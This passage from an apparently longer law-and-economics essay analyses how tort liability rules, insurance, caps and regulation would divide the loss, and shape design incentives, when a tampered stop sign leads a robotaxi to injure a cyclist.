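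Section 14 of the Apportionment Restatement prevents this. A person who is liable for failing to protect somebody from the specific risk of an intentional tort is jointly and severally liable for the intentional wrongdoer's share as well as their own. If this rule applied to the manufacturer in an otherwise several-only state, it would be liable for up to 95% of the cyclist's loss, or $950,000. After the teenager paid $20,000, the manufacturer would pay the remaining $930,000, and the cyclist would be fully compensated.

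The rule might not apply to a prank. Altering a sign is intentional, but an intentional tort against the cyclist generally requires that the teenager wanted to cause harmful contact or was substantially certain it would follow. A teenager who never thought about cyclists was careless or reckless towards them. The manufacturer could also argue that section 14 is meant for those with a specific duty to protect people, such as landlords, not for companies that design products. The cyclist would answer that altered signs are exactly the risk that made the design unsafe.

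Florida's courts adopted a similar rule. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a man who was shot in a shop's car park sued the businesses responsible for security. The state's Supreme Court held that they could not reduce their liability by having the jury assign fault to the gunman. In 2023, Florida's legislature changed this for property owners and operators, but the change did not mention manufacturers. If a Florida court extended *Merrill Crossings* to vehicle design, an injured cyclist could collect the full $1,000,000 if a saboteur caused the vehicle's mistake, but would collect $320,000 if a prankster caused the same mistake and the same injuries.

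### Caps on public liability and the British insurer

A legal cap on the road authority's liability can change these figures. Texas caps what one person can recover from a county at $100,000, compared with $250,000 from the state or a city. A $100,000 cap would not affect the $50,000 the authority owes under several-only liability. Under joint and several liability, it would reduce the authority's payment from $163,333 to $100,000 and add the $63,333 difference to the manufacturer's.

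| Rule | Teenager pays | Manufacturer pays | Road authority pays | Cyclist receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several-only | $20,000 | $250,000 | $50,000 | $320,000 |
| Several-only, with section 14 applied to the manufacturer | $20,000 | $930,000 | $50,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Joint and several | $20,000 | $816,667 | $163,333 | $1,000,000 |
| Joint and several, with a $100,000 cap for the authority | $20,000 | $880,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |

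If the authority is completely immune, the cyclist loses another $50,000 under several-only liability, at least in states where the jury can still assign the authority a share of the fault. Under joint and several liability, the manufacturer would pay $980,000.

In Britain, the vehicle's insurer pays the cyclist $1,000,000 however fault is divided, then seeks to recover the money from those liable. English law generally makes wrongdoers who cause the same injury jointly and severally liable, so the insurer could recover up to $980,000 from the manufacturer if it proved a defect, even though the teenager was mostly to blame. The vehicle's records of how it read the sign could help prove one. If the insurer could not prove a defect, and the road authority owed the cyclist no duty, it would recover only the teenager's $20,000.

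## Which rule gives the strongest reason to build robust vehicles

How a court divides the cyclist's loss also affects how companies build future robotaxis, because a manufacturer has more reason to prevent crashes when it expects to pay for them.

### Precautions and expected harm

Economists usually judge accident law by its total cost, which is what people spend on precautions plus the harm from the accidents that still happen. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, sets out the standard model in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). If a company spends *x* on precautions, the probability of an accident is *p*(*x*), and an accident causes harm *h*, the total cost is:

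*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

Each extra precaution usually reduces the probability of harm by less than the one before. The best level of spending is where another dollar of precautions would prevent exactly a dollar of expected harm. American judges have used a similar comparison since *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand weighed the burden of a precaution against the probability and severity of the injury.

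A company takes a precaution when it saves the company more than it costs. Strict liability aligns the company's interest with the public's by making it pay for all the harm it causes. Negligence does so by making it pay only if it spent less on precautions than was best for the public. In a simple model, both rules lead to the same precautions. But a court applying strict liability only has to measure the harm, while a court applying negligence must also work out what the company should have done. That court will overlook any precaution it cannot observe, such as how patiently engineers searched for stickers that mislead their software.

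An example with invented figures helps to compare the rules. Suppose that tampering causes three injuries a year in a fleet of 10,000 robotaxis, and that each injury costs $1 million. A fix costing $150 per vehicle each year would prevent two of those injuries. It would cost $1.5 million a year and save $2 million, reducing the total annual cost from $3 million to $2.5 million. The fix is therefore worth making, but the manufacturer will make it only if it bears at least 75% of the losses that the fix prevents.

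### Tamperers who cannot pay

The simple model works only if the people who cause harm can pay for it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, examined what happens when they cannot. Somebody with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is the most they can lose. They therefore take too little care, and people with very few assets may take none.

If one altered stop sign in 1,000 leads to a $1,000,000 injury, altering a sign causes $1,000 of expected harm. A teenager with $20,000 would expect to pay $20 if the police caught every culprit, and $2 if they caught one in ten. An expected payment that small is unlikely to deter even the few tamperers who think about it.

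Among the remedies Shavell considers, compulsory insurance and minimum asset requirements suit activities that need a licence, but altering a sign is not a licensed activity. Another remedy is to extend liability to somebody who has money and can control the wrongdoer, as the law does with employers. A manufacturer cannot control the teenager, but it can control whether its vehicles misread the altered sign, which can prevent the injury just as well.

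In *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) raise the same question about people who misuse AI systems and cannot pay for the harm they cause. They think misuse is unlikely with autonomous vehicles, because users have few ways to instruct them. That limit does not prevent tampering, because a tamperer does not have to be a user.

Companies can also be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay all the damages they owe. Suppose the manufacturer in the example could raise no more than $2 million to pay damages. If it were strictly liable for every crash, it would pay $2 million without the fix and $1 million with it, so it would not spend $1.5 million on the fix. If it were fully liable but only for defects, it would pay $2 million without the fix and nothing with it, so it would make the fix. This is why Shavell found the problem less serious under negligence, where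 proper care ends a company's liability instead of only making it less likely. This matters most for an attack on a whole fleet.

Which company pays can also matter. Pommey (2026) shows that the division of penalties among several wrongdoers is important when some of them may be judgment-proof, or unable to pay what they owe. Economists often treat the division as unimportant because the parties can adjust their contracts to allow for it. But a small taxi firm that buys robotaxis from a wealthy manufacturer might go bankrupt before it could pass a large loss on.

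### Tamperers who adapt

Tamperers, unlike fog, can respond to improved cameras by looking for another trick. If the $1.5 million fix stops two injuries but tamperers then cause one more by a different method, the fix saves only $1 million, which is less than it costs. A manufacturer should therefore judge a fix by how many injuries remain after tamperers have responded to it.

Protecting one target may also just move the crime to another, as when a thief who finds one car well protected steals a different one. This is less likely with an altered stop sign, because the tamperer usually cannot choose which vehicle arrives next. If most robotaxis can resist stickers, saboteurs may stop using them, which would protect other companies' vehicles too. Each company would then be tempted to let its competitors pay for the fix, which is an argument for requiring all of them to make it.

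Economic models of automated vehicles often leave out tamperers. The players in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019), for example, are a lawmaker, a manufacturer and road users. Models of software security are closer to this problem. In *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?*, August and Tunca (2011) compare three policies. The first makes the software company pay for losses from attacks that happen before it knows of the weakness. The second makes it pay what users spend on installing its security updates. The third requires it to meet a security standard during development.

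A standard of that kind affects only software not yet written, while liability can also affect how a company treats its existing products. Making companies pay to install updates would change little for robotaxis, because a company that runs its own fleet already pays for them.

### The same fix under each rule

The table compares the rules assuming that each injury resembles the invented crash and that the tamperer can pay $20,000. For the design-defect rules, it also assumes that courts make no mistakes, so they hold the manufacturer liable for the two injuries the fix would have prevented but not for the third.

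| Rule | What the fix saves the manufacturer | Does it spend $1.5 million on the fix? |
|---|---|---|
| Only tamperers are liable | Nothing | No |
| Design defect, manufacturer bears 25% | $0.5 million | No |
| Design defect, manufacturer bears about 82% | $1.63 million | Yes |
| Insurer pays first and always recovers from the manufacturer | $1.96 million | Yes |
| Insurer pays first, without recourse | Nothing directly | Only if premiums reflect the fix |
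| Regulator requires the fix | The penalty for leaving it out | Yes, if the penalty is large enough |

If only tamperers are liable, they pay $60,000 in total and the victims bear the other $2.94 million. The manufacturer has no legal reason to make the fix, although bad publicity might give it a commercial one.

In the design-defect rows, a manufacturer that pays only 25% of the loss leaves out a fix worth making, even if the jury is right to put most of the blame on the teenager. Under joint and several liability, its share rises to about 82% and it makes the fix. The fix also saves on the cost of defending lawsuits, so even with a 25% share, the manufacturer would make it if each claim cost more than $500,000 to defend.

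When the insurer pays first, the manufacturer will make the fix if it expects the insurer to recover $980,000 from it in at least 77% of the cases the fix would prevent.

Premiums can have the same effect as recourse if insurers can tell which vehicles have the fix. If we ignore the tamperers' small payments, fair insurance against these injuries would cost $300 a vehicle without the fix and $100 with it, so an operator would gain by paying $150 more for a vehicle that had it. But if insurers cannot tell, every operator pays the same premium and no operator gains from buying the safer vehicle. Shavell (2005) concludes more generally, in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they cannot. Weil and colleagues suggest linking premiums to safety standards and certification,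 which could give insurers the information they need.

A mandate works regardless of how the courts divide the loss, but the regulator has to choose the right fix. If the fix cost $250 a vehicle, the manufacturer would spend $2.5 million to prevent $2 million of harm. A manufacturer liable for the harm would sensibly refuse to make the fix, but a mandate would force it to.

Neither a mandate nor an accurate design-defect rule makes the manufacturer pay for the injuries that the fix cannot prevent. Fares then leave out $100 of harm per vehicle each year, so people take slightly more robotaxi rides than they would if fares covered the full cost. The manufacturer also has less reason to look for a better fix. Strict liability for every crash would address both problems, but it would also make the manufacturer pay for some crimes it had no reasonable way to prevent.

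### Paying damages to the state

Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that even this kind of strict liability would tend to leave accident risks the same as they would be with no liability. In his example, two autonomous vehicles collide and each traveller loses $25,000. Without liability, each traveller bears that loss. With strict liability, each manufacturer pays the traveller in the other vehicle $25,000 and recovers the money from its own customers through a charge per mile. In both cases, each traveller bears only half of the accident's $50,000 cost and so demands too little safety.

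Shavell proposes that manufacturers pay the damages to the state instead. Travellers would then bear both their own losses and the charge, which together come to the full $50,000.

The argument could apply if an altered sign made two robotaxis collide, but it does not apply to the cyclist. Without liability, neither the manufacturer nor its passengers would bear any of the cyclist's $1,000,000 loss. With strict liability, the manufacturer would bear nearly all of it, so liability makes a large difference. Making the manufacturer pay the state instead would give it the same incentive but leave the cyclist uncompensated. The model also relies on travellers to demand safe vehicles, but someone hailing a robotaxi cannot know how well its software handles stickers.

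### Mistakes by courts

With the 82% share, the fix pays for itself only if at least about 92% of valid claims succeed. It saves the manufacturer $1.63 million if they all succeed. If one in five fails because the sign has disappeared or the jury misunderstands the software, the saving falls to $1.31 million and the manufacturer leaves the fix out. Stremitzer and Tabbach analyse liability rules when some wrongdoers are insolvent and courts also make mistakes, for example because of hindsight bias. Tampering combines the two problems, because when the tamperer cannot pay, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the court judges the manufacturer's design correctly.

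According to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, manufacturers may spend too much on safety if they expect courts to set the standard too high, and too little if courts rely on industry custom, which can lag behind the best level of safety. Judge Hand warned in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without working radios, that a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt a new device. By that reasoning, checking a robotaxi's cameras against its map could be a reasonable precaution even if no company did it.

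Too high a standard does the most damage when courts also cannot tell which injuries a precaution would have prevented. Suppose a court wrongly requires the $250 fix and holds a manufacturer that left it out liable for all three injuries. Leaving out the fix would cost the manufacturer up to $2.94 million, so it would spend $2.5 million to prevent $2 million of harm. Punitive damages can cause the same overspending.

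Hindsight bias among jurors may harm vehicle design less than its critics fear. If juries blame the manufacturer for every crash no matter what it did, the fix still saves it the cost of two injuries, as it would under strict liability, so the manufacturer still makes the fix. It also has to pay for the third injury, but that added cost is more likely to affect how many robotaxis it runs than how it builds them.

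### Secrecy about known weaknesses

When liability depends on what a company knew, learning about a weakness can be expensive. If an engineer proves that a sticker misleads the whole fleet, the company must either pay for a fix or carry on with a record that a jury may later read. Winkelman and colleagues expect courts to give weight to earlier exploitation of a weakness, which also gives companies a reason to keep incidents quiet. But hiding incidents is risky, because secrecy and deception are among the things that Marchant and Bazzi say turn jurors against manufacturers. A company may therefore prefer never to run tests that could reveal a weakness.

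Under strict liability, a company gains nothing by staying unaware of a weakness, because it pays for the harm whether or not it knew. It therefore benefits from finding weaknesses it can fix cheaply. It still has little reason to tell anyone else, since publishing a weakness helps competitors and tamperers.

A regulator can require companies to report weaknesses in confidence, and can then warn their competitors. To encourage honest reports, legislators could prevent claimants from using a report as evidence if the company fixed the weakness by a set deadline. American courts already have a similar rule for repairs made after an accident, which claimants generally cannot use to prove that the earlier design was defective. A company that misses the deadline should lose the protection, because otherwise companies could report a weakness and never fix it.

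### Vehicles that stop for everything

A manufacturer could avoid most claims about missed signs by making its vehicles brake whenever anything looked unusual. If the $150 fix also caused needless stops that led to $600,000 of injuries a year in rear-end collisions, its benefit would fall from $2 million to $1.4 million, which is less than the fix costs.

A manufacturer might make a fix that reduces missed signs but causes needless braking, because courts often blame the driver behind for a rear-end collision. If it were liable for missed signs but not for needless braking, it would build overly cautious vehicles. Liability should therefore cover both kinds of mistake. The British insurance scheme may come closest to this, at least where the insurer can recover from the manufacturer.

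Commercial pressure also discourages excessive caution. Passengers dislike a taxi that keeps stopping, and pranksters can easily trap a vehicle that stops for any odd object.

### Delaying vehicles that are safer on average

Strong incentives could also keep safe vehicles off the road. Suppose human drivers covering the same distance would injure 20 people a year, compared with eight for the robotaxis, including the three injuries from tampering. If each injury costs $1 million, the robotaxis save $12 million a year without the fix, and the fix adds a net $0.5 million a year. Keeping the fleet off the road for just over two weeks while engineers finished the fix would cancel its net benefit for a year.

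There is some evidence of this effect in aviation. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) cites a study by Nelson and Drews of small private and business aircraft. It found that strict product liability had increased the accident rate by reducing sales of new aircraft, so people flew older, more dangerous ones. People might similarly go on driving themselves if liability made robotaxis scarce or expensive.

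In the example, though, liability for tampering is too small to have much effect. Even if the manufacturer paid for all three injuries, the cost would be $300 per vehicle each year. The manufacturer might worry more about the small chance of an enormous judgment. A rule that banned all driverless service until the fix was ready would be much more likely to cause delay than one that gave existing fleets a few months to install it.

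Weil and colleagues suggest easing liability for technologies that are demonstrably safer, such as future autonomous vehicles. That could speed up their introduction, but exempting any vehicle safer on average than a human driver would remove the manufacturer's reason to make it robust to tampering. A public subsidy for safe vehicles would avoid this problem, because the manufacturer would still pay for the crashes it could have prevented.

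### Less care by road authorities

If the manufacturer pays for crashes at altered signs, a city may have less incentive to repair them. Suppose faster repairs would cost a city $200,000 a year and prevent one of the three injuries. The repairs would be worthwhile, but with the fault shares used earlier, the city would save only $50,000 under several-only liability, or $163,333 under joint and several liability. Neither amount covers the cost, and immunity or a low cap would weaken the incentive further.

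Making the manufacturer jointly liable therefore does not create the problem. It also increases the city's incentive and gives the manufacturer a reason to help, since a company that expected to pay about $817,000 for the injury could save money by paying for the $200,000 of repairs itself, if the law allowed it.

Under early theories of accident law, such as Guido Calabresi's in 1970, whoever could avoid the accident most cheaply would bear the loss. In the example, the city can prevent an injury for $200,000, while the fix costs $750,000 for each injury it prevents. If the city's repairs prevented one of the injuries that the fix would also prevent, the fix would save only $1 million and would not be worth making. This supports holding cities liable for reported damage that anyone can see, but not for stickers that mislead only machines.

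### Evidence on liability and regulation

These calculations assume that companies respond to the costs they face, but the evidence that product liability makes products safer is weaker than one would expect from the model. Polinsky and Shavell reviewed studies of three industries in which liability had grown sharply and concluded that any effect on safety was probably small.

John Graham used regression analysis to test whether product liability had reduced American road deaths between 1950 and 1988. He found no statistically significant effect, though more liability went with slightly more deaths. Graham also studied five safety problems, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank and the Jeep CJ's roll bar, and found that manufacturers had responded mainly to regulators and to worries about their reputation. Liability was not necessary for any of the five improvements, though it may have been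 sufficient for some or made them happen sooner.

Manufacturers of private and business aircraft spent $24 million on liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. The fatal accident rate, which had been falling for years, fell more slowly after liability increased. Lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from an average of two a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87, while the vaccine stayed essentially the same.

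Such comparisons cannot show what would have happened without the lawsuits. Polinsky and Shavell quote a review by Kessler and Rubinfeld, who consider such work only suggestive because regulation and other influences on accidents were changing at the same time. National totals can also hide an improvement in one component.

The evidence for car safety regulation is stronger. Lloyd Orr analysed records of fatal accidents from 1975 to 1978 and estimated that new regulations had saved as many as 9,200 lives. Crandall and colleagues found separately that safer car design since 1966 had greatly reduced deaths among vehicle occupants. However, regulation does not always succeed. An early study of the American consumer product safety agency predicted that its rules would have little effect.

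The liability studies may understate how much liability could protect cyclists. Polinsky and Shavell emphasise that companies already have a reason to protect their customers, who will stop buying a dangerous product. A pizza restaurant loses business if its food makes customers ill, but probably not if its delivery vans hit pedestrians. Polinsky and Shavell therefore think the case for liability is stronger when the victim is not a customer. This difference is smaller for robotaxis, because a widely reported injury to a cyclist may frighten passengers too, although a sticker attack that nobody outside the company understands is less likely to frighten them.

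The studies of regulation are also an imperfect guide to tampering. Seat belts protect people from forces that never change, whereas tamperers can respond to a new rule. Engine immobilisers are a closer comparison because car thieves can also respond. The European Union required immobilisers in all new cars from 1998, and van Ours and Vollaard (2013) studied the effect of this change using Dutch data on individual car models from 1995 to 2008. Their working paper, *The Engine Immobilizer*, estimated that the device had halved the probability of theft. The later journal article, *The engine immobiliser*, put the reduction at 40%, after allowing for thieves who switched to unprotected cars. Preventing one theft meant fitting 34 cars at €50 each, or €1,700.

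This is good evidence that a cheap, compulsory device can reduce crime by outsiders even when criminals adapt. But theft is common enough to measure, while in the invented example 5,000 vehicles need the fix to prevent one injury a year. No single device protects against every kind of tampering, and thieves have since found electronic ways around some immobilisers.

Kia and Hyundai's experience allows a rough comparison between a mandate and the threat of lawsuits. The Canadian rule changed the design of their cars in Canada years before the design changed in the United States, where lawsuits and pressure from state attorneys general may have helped bring about the change.

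There is little direct evidence about software. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) surveys 123 articles from a decades-long debate, but software companies have seldom had to compensate users for poor security, so researchers have had few effects to measure. The EU's new product liability directive may provide some evidence, but its effects will be hard to isolate because the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for many digital products, applies in full only a year later, in December 2027.
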